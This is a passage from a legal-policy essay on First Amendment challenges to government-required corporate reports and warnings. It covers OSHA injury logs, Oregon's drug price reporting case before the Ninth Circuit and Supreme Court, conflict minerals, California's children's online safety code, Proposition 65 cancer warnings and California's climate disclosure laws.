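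The Secretary of Labor has accepted the court's reading of the statute for now. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* (2026), the Secretary asked the court in September to restore the rule, arguing that the judges had the power only to cancel the citation. About half the states run their own workplace safety programs, and most of these have matching rules on mental illness. The decision does not automatically repeal those state rules, as Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Strikes Down OSHA's Workplace Mental Illness Recordkeeping Rule* points out.

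Apart from keeping the logs, employers must tell OSHA within eight hours about a work-related death, and within 24 hours if a worker is admitted to a hospital or loses a limb or an eye. National Law Review's *5th Circuit May Have Opened Door to New Challenges* suggests that employers might now use the same reasoning to challenge these deadlines, because the 1970 act refers to "periodic reports" and doesn't expressly mention immediate ones. No court has accepted this theory, and OSHA could answer that the act also gives it general power to make necessary rules. Still, a legislature that wants urgent incident reports would be wise to require them explicitly in the statute.

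### Missing injuries, and whether publicity helps

Employers leave many injuries out of their logs. In a 2006 study of Michigan, Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues compared the national injury survey, which relies on employers' records, with workers' compensation claims and other sources. They estimated that the survey missed as many as 68 percent of work-related injuries and illnesses. Employers aren't to blame for every omission, because workers don't always report their injuries and some diseases appear years after the exposure that caused them.

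Some underreporting is clearly deliberate. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. More than a third reported pressure to provide insufficient medical treatment so that a case would not have to go on the log. For example, closing a wound with a bandage instead of stitches can keep the injury off the log. The Labor Department's inspector general has also pointed to missing data in employers' injury filings, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026).

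Publication could make underreporting worse, because an employer can improve its published rate either by preventing injuries or by not recording them. Commenters warned OSHA of this before it adopted the 2016 rule. The plan therefore depends heavily on the rules on reporting procedures and retaliation, which after 2019 were the only part the trade associations were still trying to overturn.

The best-known evidence that publicity improves workplace safety comes from press releases rather than injury logs. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) examined the press releases that OSHA began issuing in 2009 about employers it had caught breaking safety rules. OSHA's offices generally issued one when the proposed fine exceeded about $40,000. Employers just above and just below that cutoff should otherwise be similar, so Johnson could compare what happened at other workplaces near each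 group. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry committed far fewer violations and had fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

This is strong evidence about press releases, but not about logs. A press release describes a government inspector's findings and the size of the fine, and local newspapers may print it. A log entry is an employer's own no-fault record in a spreadsheet with hundreds of thousands of others. OSHA also writes the press releases itself, so they don't compel anyone to speak.

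There is much less research on publishing the injury records themselves. Mining is a closer comparison, because a 2010 law required mining companies that report to securities regulators to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Hans Christensen and colleagues found in 2017 that injuries at the affected mines fell by about 13 percent compared with other mines, and safety citations by about 11 percent. The records were already on a government website, so bringing them to investors' attention seems to have made a difference. But the mining records included inspectors' citations as well as the companies' own accident reports, and OSHA's database doesn't bring anything to investors' attention. It is still largely unknown whether the database has made any workplace safer.

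## Drug price reports: the closest court test

The Oklahoma trade associations dropped their speech claim against OSHA before any judge ruled on it. Drug makers brought a similar claim against Oregon, and the Ninth Circuit rejected it 2-1 in August 2025. Oregon's reports cover prices rather than hazards, but the law works much like the Toxics Release Inventory, since a company files a report with an agency and the agency posts it online. The case is therefore the best available evidence of how judges would treat the older duties.

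The plaintiff is Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade association that helped defeat Vermont's prescription data law in *Sorrell*. The Ninth Circuit decided the case as *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, named for the Oregon agency's director at the time. PhRMA has since asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear it as *PhRMA v. O'Day*.

### What Oregon requires

Oregon passed its Prescription Drug Price Transparency Act in 2018. A manufacturer must report on any drug that costs at least $100 for a month's supply, or for a shorter course of treatment, if the price rose by 10 percent or more over the previous calendar year. "Price" means the national list price. The reports go to the state's Department of Consumer and Business Services.

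Most of the required items are figures, but one is an explanation. The table's last column gives the view of Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented in the Ninth Circuit.

| Kind of item | What the manufacturer reports | Judge Bea's view |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and sales | The drug's name, price and yearly increase; time on the market; sales revenue; launch price and five years of increases; the ten highest prices paid abroad | Probably constitutional |
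| Costs and profit | Research costs paid with public funds; the costs of making, marketing, distributing and further testing the drug; profit | Unconstitutional |
| Competition | The name of any generic version | Unconstitutional |
| Explanation | The factors that contributed to the price increase; anything else the manufacturer considers relevant | Unconstitutional |

The manufacturer must also supply supporting documents. The department's rules called for a fuller explanation, with a narrative of "all major financial and nonfinancial factors" behind the decision to raise the price and behind the size of the increase. In 2025, with the appeal pending, the department changed its rule so that manufacturers submit this narrative "voluntarily". The statute still requires them to report the factors, so the change did not affect either side's reasoning.

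The department must post what it receives, except for trade secrets, which it withholds unless it decides that the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020, manufacturers had filed 1,112 reports containing 4,865 trade secret claims, more than four per report. PhRMA put the total at over 10,500 claims by the end of 2023. Such claims were rare in the first year of the Toxics Release Inventory, but Oregon's law requires information about costs and business strategy, which companies guard far more closely than a list of waste chemicals.

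Oregon had not published any of these claimed secrets by the time of the Ninth Circuit's decision, though the state's lawyer conceded that the lawsuit might have influenced this. So far, manufacturers have had to file the information they care about most only with the state.

### The trial judge strikes down the whole list

PhRMA sued in December 2019, claiming that the law compelled speech, took trade secrets without compensation, conflicted with federal trade secret law and interfered with interstate commerce. When it asked for judgment on the First Amendment claim, it challenged only the requirement to report the factors behind a price increase, not the requirements to report a drug's list price or time on the market.

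Judge Michael Mosman of the federal district court in Oregon ruled for PhRMA in early 2024. He classified the reports as commercial speech and considered nearly all the required information factual. He did not think even the explanation was nonfactual in a way that ruled out Zauderer review. But he found drug pricing controversial and thought the law made manufacturers justify their side of the controversy, so he applied intermediate scrutiny.

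The law failed that test because Oregon had offered no studies, or even anecdotes, showing that the reports would achieve the state's goals. Mosman also found that Oregon had not shown the law to be narrowly tailored. He struck down the entire reporting requirement, including the undisputed items, because he thought Oregon had waited too long to ask him to remove only the disputed one. For a time, a federal judgment held that Oregon could not require a manufacturer to report its own list price, although no judge had analyzed that question.

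### Reports to a government agency

The Ninth Circuit reversed on August 26, 2025, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. Judge Koh (2025), writing for herself and Judge Jennifer Sung, began with a long discussion of reports that companies make to the government. She distinguished these from disclosures that companies must make directly to customers or the public, such as a warning in a soda advertisement.

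Her examples of government reports resemble the older hazard duties. Makers of medical devices report injuries to the FDA, and makers of certain chemicals report to the EPA on how those chemicals are used and processed. She added that agencies often have the power to publish such reports. She also quoted a 2005 opinion from the federal appeals court in Boston, which listed environmental spill reports and accident reports among "thousands" of routine duties and called it "mistaken" to think that all of them need an extensive First Amendment analysis. Neither court was deciding a challenge to a hazard report, but both plainly regarded such reports as ordinary regulation.

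The parties disagreed about when a required report faces strict scrutiny. PhRMA argued that any such report is compelled speech and faces strict scrutiny unless it counts as commercial speech. Oregon argued that a report to the government faces strict scrutiny only if it makes the company express a political or ideological position. Under Oregon's approach, a judge would not need to decide whether a drug price report is commercial speech.

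Koh preferred Oregon's approach. Two other appeals courts had already taken it, one in a case about a tax form for large cash payments and the other about filings by investment managers. She also relied on the remark in *Riley* that a state may publish the financial forms it makes fundraisers file. She reasoned that the justices would hardly have offered a required report as the safer alternative if all such reports were presumptively unconstitutional.

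She gave Form 990 as another example of what could go wrong under PhRMA's approach. Charities must file this public form, which describes their programs and finances. Because a charity isn't selling anything, the requirement would probably face strict scrutiny, even though it has been routine for years.

Bea replied that the forms in *Riley* are commercial speech because the percentage of donations a fundraiser keeps is really the price of its services. Koh's reading seems more natural, since the Supreme Court approved of filing the forms without first asking whether they were commercial. But *Riley* did not involve a challenge to the forms, and Koh did not formally adopt Oregon's approach. She said she did not need to choose because Oregon would win under either approach, so the part of her opinion most useful to hazard reports is not binding.

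### The majority's narrower ground

Koh held that Oregon's reports are commercial speech even under PhRMA's approach. The reports contain economic facts about particular drugs on the market, and Oregon wants buyers to use those facts when they negotiate. Outside a sale, she wrote, the information has "no independent expressive meaning". A figure for distribution costs, for example, would make little sense without a product to distribute.

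She treated the explanation of a price increase the same way. A company can report as historical fact which factors it considered, without giving an opinion on whether drug prices are fair. At oral argument, Oregon said that "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" could suffice. Companies also explain price increases voluntarily, as restaurants did when they added surcharges for eggs.

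The law then passed intermediate scrutiny. Oregon is itself a large buyer of drugs, and in 2022 it spent more than $1.3 billion on prescriptions for people in its Medicaid and children's health programs. The majority held that the state has a substantial interest in helping buyers who know much less than the sellers, and that it is "common sense" that publishing cost and price information serves that interest. Koh readily found the law narrow enough because PhRMA had not proposed a shorter list or identified any item as unnecessary. She also counted in Oregon's favor that the state does the publishing. Because the law survived intermediate scrutiny, she left open whether the more lenient Zauderer review applied.

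Koh and Mosman disagreed mainly about the law's purpose. Mosman looked for evidence that it would lower drug prices and found none. Koh replied that Oregon had never claimed it would. An Oregon group supporting the law pointed to Vermont, where the number of drugs with price increases large enough to trigger reporting fell by 79 percent in the four years after a similar law passed. This is weak evidence, since other factors could have slowed price increases during those years, and Koh mentioned it only in a footnote. If the goal is to inform buyers, a published report achieves it almost automatically, but it may inform them less than the majority assumed because Oregon has withheld everything that manufacturers marked as secret.

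### Judge Bea's dissent

Bea would have applied strict scrutiny to every disclosure he thought revealed a manufacturer's pricing strategy. He gave the example of someone buying a Ford pickup, who expects the dealer to state a price but not to reveal management's tariff forecasts or its estimates of what competitors will charge. Since sellers don't normally offer such information when they propose a sale, he concluded that it is not commercial speech. Oregon did not claim that its law could survive strict scrutiny, so it would have lost under Bea's approach.

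The dissenting judge nevertheless accepted five of the items as factual, uncontroversial commercial information. In his view, whether speech is commercial depends on its content rather than its format, so he saw no need to treat a price increase differently because it appears in a government report instead of an advertisement. So even he thought Oregon could probably make companies report prices, revenue and time on the market for publication on a state website.

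But Bea, who approved of reporting revenue, disapproved of reporting profit and costs, although an accountant can check all three. He objected that Oregon's long list of costs implies that only higher costs can justify a higher price. Koh compared the list to a nutrition label, where shoppers understand that the government chose categories such as added sugar. In Koh's view, any message in the choice of categories would be Oregon's, and manufacturers remain free to dispute it. Bea answered that if this were enough, the government could attribute any compelled message to itself and the right not to speak would disappear.

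That warning is fair for slogans on license plates but less persuasive for a table on a state website. Bea's objection would also apply to almost any report. Companies report pounds of "toxic" chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, which implies that the amounts are worth worrying about, and reporting an injury rate implies that a lower rate is better.

Bea had a stronger argument from precedent. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit had applied strict scrutiny to two California laws that required reports, one on how social media companies moderate content and the other on online risks to children. Koh said those laws were different because they forced companies to give opinions on politically charged subjects. But Bea pointed out that the social media companies only had to report their existing policies, which are as much a historical fact as the reason for a price increase. He also doubted that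 drug prices are less political than hate speech. In a September 2024 poll, 47 percent of respondents ranked lower drug costs among the most important issues for their vote. The majority didn't give judges a very clear way to tell an economic controversy from a political one.

He also worried that treating reports to the government more leniently would create a loophole. Legislators could take a disclosure that companies would otherwise have to make to the public, require them to file it with an agency instead, and have the agency post it. Oregon would presumably answer that this is an improvement, because the company no longer has to deliver the message itself.

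### The request for Supreme Court review

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2025, and PhRMA asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take it on February 20, 2026. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by Kedem, Handwerker and colleagues, presents two questions. The first is whether a required report is subject to intermediate scrutiny, and survives it, so long as the government aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product. The second is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack a reasonable expectation that their trade secrets will stay secret, which would defeat their claims for compensation.

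The Ninth Circuit's ruling was narrower than both questions suggest. Koh tied Oregon's interest to fair bargaining and said that transparency for its own sake was not a sufficient reason. On trade secrets, she held only that PhRMA had not shown that every possible disclosure would be an unconstitutional taking. Bea agreed on that point.

Kedem and colleagues are more convincing when they call the majority's reasoning circular. Every disclosure law reduces the gap between what two people know, so if that were enough, every such law would pass. They quote Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, who wrote as an appeals court judge in a 2014 case about meat labels that an interest in "giving consumers information" is "plainly not enough". The petition also cites a 1996 decision that consumers' curiosity did not justify a Vermont law requiring dairies to disclose on labels that they used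 a growth hormone.

These cases threaten hazard reports less than they threaten price reports. Vermont did not claim that its label protected anyone's health, and the court counted that against the state. In the meat case, the judges upheld the labels partly because they could help shoppers respond to outbreaks of food poisoning and partly because Congress had required similar labels since 1890. A regulator defending a report on chlorine tanks or liver failure could cite public safety, which is a much stronger reason than curiosity.

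The petition also distinguishes reports that the government publishes from those it keeps confidential. The tax form in the earlier case went only to the Internal Revenue Service, whereas Oregon wants the public to read its reports. If the Court adopted that distinction, the worst-case scenarios in federal reading rooms would fall between the two categories, and the Toxics Release Inventory would clearly fall in the published category, which is more open to legal challenge. The petition's examples of similar laws include those requiring reports on climate-related financial risk and content moderation, but none of the four older hazard duties, so PhRMA is not openly asking the Court to endanger those duties.

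The Supreme Court's docket page for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026) shows that Oregon at first waived its right to respond to the petition. On March 26 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed a brief supporting PhRMA, and four days later the Court asked Oregon for a response. The timing doesn't prove that the brief influenced the justices, who often ask for a response when something in a petition interests them.

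xAI's brief was the only one from an outsider before that request. In it, Burnham, Mehes and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner*, take the drug makers' side at the stage when the Court is deciding whether to hear the case. xAI doesn't sell medicines, but it does have a disclosure case of its own in the Ninth Circuit. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a page about a brief that the company's opponents filed, xAI is appealing a ruling that refused to block California's law on disclosing AI training data. The decision in *Stolfi* is binding precedent for the judges who hear that appeal, so xAI has an obvious interest in seeing the Supreme Court overturn it.

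On June 22, 2026, the Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the case, Moreno (2026) reported for Law360. The Solicitor General will answer for the government. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, notes that the justices make this request in only about a dozen of the thousands of cases brought to them each term, and takes it as a sign that they are considering hearing this one. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, but the inference is reasonable. The request is awkward for the government because it runs all four of the older reporting programs and presumably does not want a ruling that makes them harder to defend.

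### What each outcome would mean for hazard reports

If the Court declines to hear the case, *Stolfi* will remain binding in the nine western states of the Ninth Circuit, though the refusal would not mean that the justices agree with it. Judges there would have to follow its holding that Oregon's price reports are commercial speech, but they could ignore Koh's broader discussion of government reports. The two 2024 decisions on social media and children's risks would also remain binding.

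A Supreme Court decision for Oregon on the majority's narrow ground would help some hazard reports more than others. Reports of harmful drug reactions would probably benefit most, because they concern a product on the market and doctors and patients can use them to choose treatments. An accident plan is harder to treat as information for buyers, because the people who live near a chlorine tank are generally not buying the chlorine, and an injury log doesn't describe a product at all. If the Court instead adopted the broader approach that Koh preferred but did not apply, nearly all of the older duties would be safe, because reports of pounds of solvent or days away from work are not political or ideological statements. A report that requires a company to judge a disputed danger would be less certain to qualify.

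A ruling along the lines of Bea's dissent would first put at risk the explanatory parts of hazard reports, such as a drug company's periodic analysis of adverse reactions and the alternative accident scenario that a chemical plant chooses for itself. The figures might be at risk too, because Bea accepted the numbers in the drug price reports as commercial facts, of the kind a seller might give a buyer, and few of the numbers in an accident plan or injury log fit that description. Hazard reporting duties might still survive strict scrutiny, because preventing deaths is a more compelling interest than improving Oregon's bargaining position. The government could also cite the passage in *NIFLA* about health and safety warnings "long considered permissible". But it would have to prove that each duty is narrowly tailored, which it has never had to do.

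The Court could instead accept that the reports are commercial speech but require real evidence that they work. Several of the older duties would then be harder to defend. It would be easy to show that the Toxics Release Inventory informs the public, but the evidence that it made the air cleaner is much weaker. OSHA would have even less evidence to defend its injury database. The FDA would have a stronger case, because it uses reports of drug reactions to find dangers that clinical trials missed.

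Kedem and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that the Court could stop giving commercial speech less protection than other speech. This would be the most disruptive result for hazard reports because it would remove the main way a report on a product avoids strict scrutiny. It seems unlikely, because the footnote relies on separate opinions by Justice Thomas and the Court can decide the case without going nearly that far.

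A decision for PhRMA on trade secrets alone would leave the speech question unchanged, but governments might have to pay companies whose secrets they publish from required reports. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, reached a similar result in 2002, when it blocked a Massachusetts law that allowed officials to publish cigarette ingredients. Koh suggested that companies have less reason to expect secrecy for health and safety information because governments have long required its disclosure. That reasoning would help regulators who publish hazard reports, though the cigarette case shows that a connection to health is not always enough to permit publication.

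## Reports and warnings that courts blocked or questioned

Oregon has so far kept its entire price-reporting requirement. Governments did worse in four other disputes, over minerals from war zones, children's online safety, cancer warnings and climate change. In two of them, the courts blocked only part of the required reporting, and the rest looks much like an older hazard report.

### Conflict minerals

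In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a law mostly about banks, Congress also tried to cut off money to armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Some of these groups profited from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which are used in phones, jewelry and many other products. Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require public companies to investigate where their minerals came from.

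Under the SEC's 2012 rule, a company whose products needed any of the four minerals had to make a reasonable inquiry into the minerals' country of origin. If it had reason to believe they came from the DRC or a neighboring country, it had to trace its supply chain further, file a report on what it had done, and post the report on its website. The report had to list any products that had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free.'" A product counted as conflict free only if its minerals did not directly or indirectly finance or benefit armed groups in the region.

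The National Association of Manufacturers sued, but it challenged only the required phrase on free speech grounds, not the rest of the report. In April 2014, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled for the association. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote for the majority that the phrase was a metaphor for moral responsibility for a war and made a company "confess blood on its hands".

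Randolph applied intermediate scrutiny, and the SEC lost because it had no evidence that less restrictive alternatives would fail to work as well. Companies could have described their products in their own words, or the government could have compiled its own list of affected products from the information companies submitted. A government list would still depend on company filings, which is consistent with how the EPA runs the Toxics Release Inventory.

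Randolph also refused to review the rule more leniently just because it was part of securities law, which is less reassuring for regulators. Otherwise, he reasoned, Congress could make companies disclose the labor conditions in their foreign factories or their directors' political ideologies, and he thought both requirements would be plainly unconstitutional. The factory example is startling because the same 2010 act requires mining companies to give investors their safety records. But he mentioned factories only in passing, and a count of mine accidents, unlike the statement this rule required, doesn't imply that a company helped finance a war.

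In July 2014 the full D.C. Circuit held in the meat label case that Zauderer review can cover disclosures that aren't meant to prevent deception, so the panel had to reconsider. In August 2015 it reached the same result by two votes to one. The majority held that Zauderer review applies only to advertising and point-of-sale labels, not to reports to the SEC. It added that the phrase was controversial, and that the SEC had not shown that requiring it would help anyone in the Congo. The majority also warned that if an official definition were enough to make a slogan factual, the government could force companies to say their products are not "environmentally sustainable".

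Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, pointing out that the phrase was a defined term in a specialized filing and that a company could explain it in the same document. That is a fair point about investors, who are used to defined terms. But the phrase covered very different companies. Once a temporary allowance for uncertain cases ran out, a company that had failed to trace its tin would have had to use the same words as one that had bought it from a militia. The Government Accountability Office estimated that 67 percent of the companies that filed in 2014 could not determine which country their minerals came from, and none could tell whether the minerals had financed armed groups.

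Two weeks after the 2014 decision, SEC staff told companies to file on schedule without the phrase, so most of the duty survived the ruling. The staff weakened it more in 2017, when they said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the detailed report on their supply chains.

The majority's narrow reading of Zauderer is a bigger problem for hazard reports than its objection to the phrase, because hardly any hazard reports appear at the point of sale. Other appeals courts don't have to follow that reading.

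### Risks to children online

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 covered online services that children were likely to use. Before offering a new service, a company had to write an assessment of the risks it posed to children. The assessment had to address, among other things, whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", whether it could bring them into contact with dangerous people, and whether features such as autoplay kept them online longer. The company also had to write a plan, with a timetable, to reduce the risks before children could use the service.

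The company had to give the assessment to the state attorney general within five business days of a written request, and the state had to keep it confidential. One might expect a confidential filing to be the least objectionable arrangement.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued, and in August 2024 the Ninth Circuit held in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that the assessment requirement probably violated the First Amendment. Judge Milan Smith wrote that it made companies "opine on potential harm to children". He also objected that requiring a plan to reduce the risks made companies act as censors for the state, because the obvious way to reduce a risk from content is to remove it or keep children away from it. The court applied strict scrutiny, and California lost because it could instead have encouraged voluntary content filters, educated parents and children,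 or enforced existing criminal laws.

Smith wrote that requiring businesses to "measure and disclose to the government certain types of risks" created by their services "might not create a problem". He objected to California's requirement because the risk it covered was that children would see "disfavored speech".

This is probably the most useful sentence for regulators in any of the decisions that went against them. Chlorine leaks, liver failure and broken arms aren't speech, and the government can tell a company to build a stronger tank without censoring anyone. But Smith wrote only "might", didn't say which types of risk he meant, and didn't need the sentence to reach the result.

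The decision also shows the risk of mixing different kinds of questions in one assessment. The question about autoplay had little to do with what children read or watched. But every assessment had to address harmful content, so the court blocked the whole assessment. It sent most of the act's other provisions, including limits on the use of children's data, back to the trial judge.

Three weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked California's requirement that large social media companies report to the state how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. The court applied strict scrutiny, reasoning that even a company that only described its existing policies had to take a position on what belonged in those contested categories.

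### Cancer warnings

Proposition 65, which California voters approved a month after Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, requires warnings instead of reports. A business with ten or more employees must warn people before it knowingly exposes them to a chemical on the state's list. The usual warning is that the chemical is "known to the State of California to cause cancer".

California has to list some chemicals based on the conclusions of other bodies, including the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization. The agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people encounter. In 2015 it classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The EPA and several foreign regulators concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. California listed glyphosate in 2017,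 and farm groups and the manufacturer, Monsanto, sued.

In *NAWG v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit ruled against even a milder warning that California had written especially for glyphosate. It would have told buyers that the international agency considered glyphosate probably carcinogenic, that the EPA considered it not likely to be, and that other authorities agreed with the EPA. All of this was true, but the majority held that the warning still conveyed an overall message that glyphosate was unsafe, which was at best disputed. The majority also held that California could spread its view in other ways, such as on its own website or in its own advertising.

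California seems to have described the disagreement about as fairly as it could. The majority was probably right, though, that shoppers treat any warning label as a sign that something is wrong with the product. A regulator therefore can't rely on attribution alone to defend a disputed statement in court, at least when the statement is on a label. This weakens the argument that a company has little reason to object if its worst-case scenario attributes the assumptions to the EPA. But those assumptions concern things such as wind speed and tank size, and the plan doesn't tell customers that a product may give them cancer.

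Proposition 65 warnings about acrylamide raised a similar dispute. Acrylamide forms when people fry, roast or bake starchy foods, and it is found in chips, bread and coffee. It causes cancer in laboratory animals, but studies of people who eat more of it have not shown a clear link. The California Chamber of Commerce sued over the warnings, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped new lawsuits to enforce them, citing "robust disagreement by reputable scientific sources". The court also thought that the word "known" misled people, because a chemical can legally count as "known" to cause cancer on the basis of animal studies alone. In May 2025 a federal trial judge permanently barred enforcement of the cancer warning for acrylamide in food.

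These rulings left both chemicals on California's list and left Proposition 65's warnings for other chemicals in place. Acrylamide is also on the Toxics Release Inventory, and a scientist who doubts that acrylamide in toast causes cancer could still sign a plant's report of how much it releases without hesitation.

### California's emissions figures and climate risk reports

California's two climate laws allow a fairly direct comparison between an inventory and a forecast because the same judges considered both laws together. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 253 and SB 261 in October 2023. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

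SB 253 applies to companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must publicly disclose their greenhouse gas emissions every year, in three categories that Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes:

- Scope 1 covers sources that the company owns or controls, such as a bakery chain's ovens and delivery trucks.
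- Scope 2 covers the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that the company buys.
- Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions from sources outside the company's control, such as the tractors of the farmers who grow its wheat.

SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on how climate change could hurt them financially and what they have done about it.

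The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged both laws. In August 2025 Judge Otis Wright, of the federal district court in Los Angeles, found that both regulate commercial speech but refused to block either one. He applied Zauderer review to the emissions figures and intermediate scrutiny to the more subjective risk assessments, according to *Court Denies Bid to Block California Climate Disclosure Laws*, from the news aggregator Particle News. He accepted that California wanted to give investors reliable information and to reduce emissions, according to ELR's summary, *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. California Air Resources Board* (2025).

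The business groups appealed and asked for a quick decision. They argued that the laws would make companies "speak the State's preferred views on climate change", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. That November, the Ninth Circuit's two-sentence *Order* (2025) blocked SB 261 during the appeal but left SB 253 in force, without giving reasons. The groups then withdrew their emergency application to the U.S. Supreme Court.

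A year later, on November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit gave its reasons in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. By two votes to one, it let the Scope 1 and Scope 2 requirements stand and held that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 were probably unconstitutional.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, classified Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her comparison of emissions disclosures to "product warnings in capital markets". The disclosures don't require a company to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether Zauderer review was available. It credited studies in which mandatory reporting of this kind reduced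 emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. That is better evidence than the EPA has for the Toxics Release Inventory.

California had also argued that the figures would counter misleading environmental claims. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* lists this goal among the interests the court accepted, but Morrison Foerster reports that the court rejected it for lack of evidence. Morrison Foerster is probably right, since it explains the court's reasoning in some detail.

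**Scope 3** disclosures are also numerical, but the majority applied strict scrutiny because it held that they describe other businesses' conduct and are too far removed from the reporting company's own operations to count as commercial speech. A company would have to collect the data from its suppliers and customers or rely on industry averages, and the court doubted that either method would be accurate enough to justify the requirement. It suggested that the state could encourage voluntary reporting or publish its own estimates.

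Drug companies also report what happens to other people, but they only have to pass on and follow up on the reports they receive, while a company reporting Scope 3 emissions has to estimate the emissions of thousands of suppliers and customers.

The majority distinguished the climate risk report required by SB 261 from a record of past emissions because companies would have to predict uncertain future conditions, including legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. They would also have to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court treated this as noncommercial speech on a politically contested subject, and the law failed strict scrutiny. According to Morrison Foerster, the court reasoned that California could encourage voluntary disclosures or regulate emissions directly.

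The inventory requirement survived, but SB 261's forecasting requirement did not. Because SB 261 also asked for judgments about strategy on a politically divisive subject, it is unclear from the ruling which of these features mattered most. A worst-case scenario for a propane tank is also a forecast, but the EPA fixes nearly all the assumptions, and the cube-root calculation doesn't depend on anyone's politics. An open-ended report on what could go wrong and how well the company is prepared would be much closer to what SB 261 required.

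Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked all of SB 253. He argued that emissions figures don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. His reasoning would also threaten requirements for injury logs and accident plans, because the connection to investors that the majority relied on is one of the few grounds for treating them as commercial speech.

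The first Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports fell due the day after the ruling. Wright must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that Nguyen raised this possibility at the January hearing and that the state's lawyer agreed it would be appropriate. Under a clause in SB 253, courts must keep the valid parts if they strike down others, which should help the state. If Wright decides that the parts can't be separated, he could block the Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports too. The ruling concerned only a temporary block, so both sides can still present more evidence, and either could ask for rehearing or Supreme Court review.

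### What the courts objected to

The table compares the statements at issue in these disputes by who received them.

| What the company had to state | Who received it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Products "not found to be" conflict free | The SEC and the public | Blocked |
| Where minerals came from and how the company traced them | The SEC and the public | Not challenged as compelled speech |
| Risks to children from an online service | The state, in confidence | Blocked |
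| How a platform moderates hate speech and similar content | The state, which published the reports | Blocked |
| Cancer risk from glyphosate or from acrylamide in food | Customers | Blocked |
| Emissions from the company's own operations and purchased energy | The public | Allowed so far |
| Emissions from suppliers and customers | The public | Blocked for now |
| Financial risks from climate change | The public | Blocked for now |

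Whether a reporting requirement survives in court depends more on the report's subject than on its audience. A company has the best chance of winning when the government makes it pass judgment on something that people dispute for moral, political or scientific reasons, and a much worse chance when it only has to report facts about its own operations. The audience predicts very little, since the requirement for confidential children's risk assessments failed while the one for public emissions figures has survived.

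The courts also repeatedly asked why the government couldn't publish the information itself. That question is reasonable for glyphosate, since California knows as much about the cancer studies as a wheat farmer does. It is much less reasonable when only the company has the information, because the state can't publish a plant's chlorine inventory or a warehouse's injuries unless someone reports them first.

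Critics think courts have stretched doctrines made for other disputes. The right not to speak began with a case about children who refused to salute a flag, and Zauderer review began with one about a lawyer's newspaper advertisement. Law professor Robert Post argues that the Constitution protects public debate for the sake of speakers but commercial speech mainly for the sake of the audience. If so, courts should seldom treat a rule that gives the audience more information with the suspicion they reserve for forced declarations of belief. *Corporations Win “Free Speech” Right To Hide Pollution* (2026), a headline from the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest, makes the complaint more bluntly but leaves out the emissions that companies must still report.

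The critics are most persuasive about SB 261. Federal securities rules have long required public companies to describe the main risks to their business, and those descriptions include many predictions about lawsuits, regulation and reputation. A judge could answer that these rules protect people buying securities, whereas SB 261 also covers private companies. But it seems odd to call a risk report too burdensome and then suggest that the state regulate a company's emissions directly, which would usually cost the company far more.

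The critics have a weaker case on the children's assessments, which did concern what people may say and read online, and on the conflict minerals phrase, which Congress wanted partly to embarrass companies. Bennett's dissent makes the opposite complaint, that the majority stretched commercial speech to cover figures that are not part of a proposed sale.

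## Why the older duties were rarely challenged

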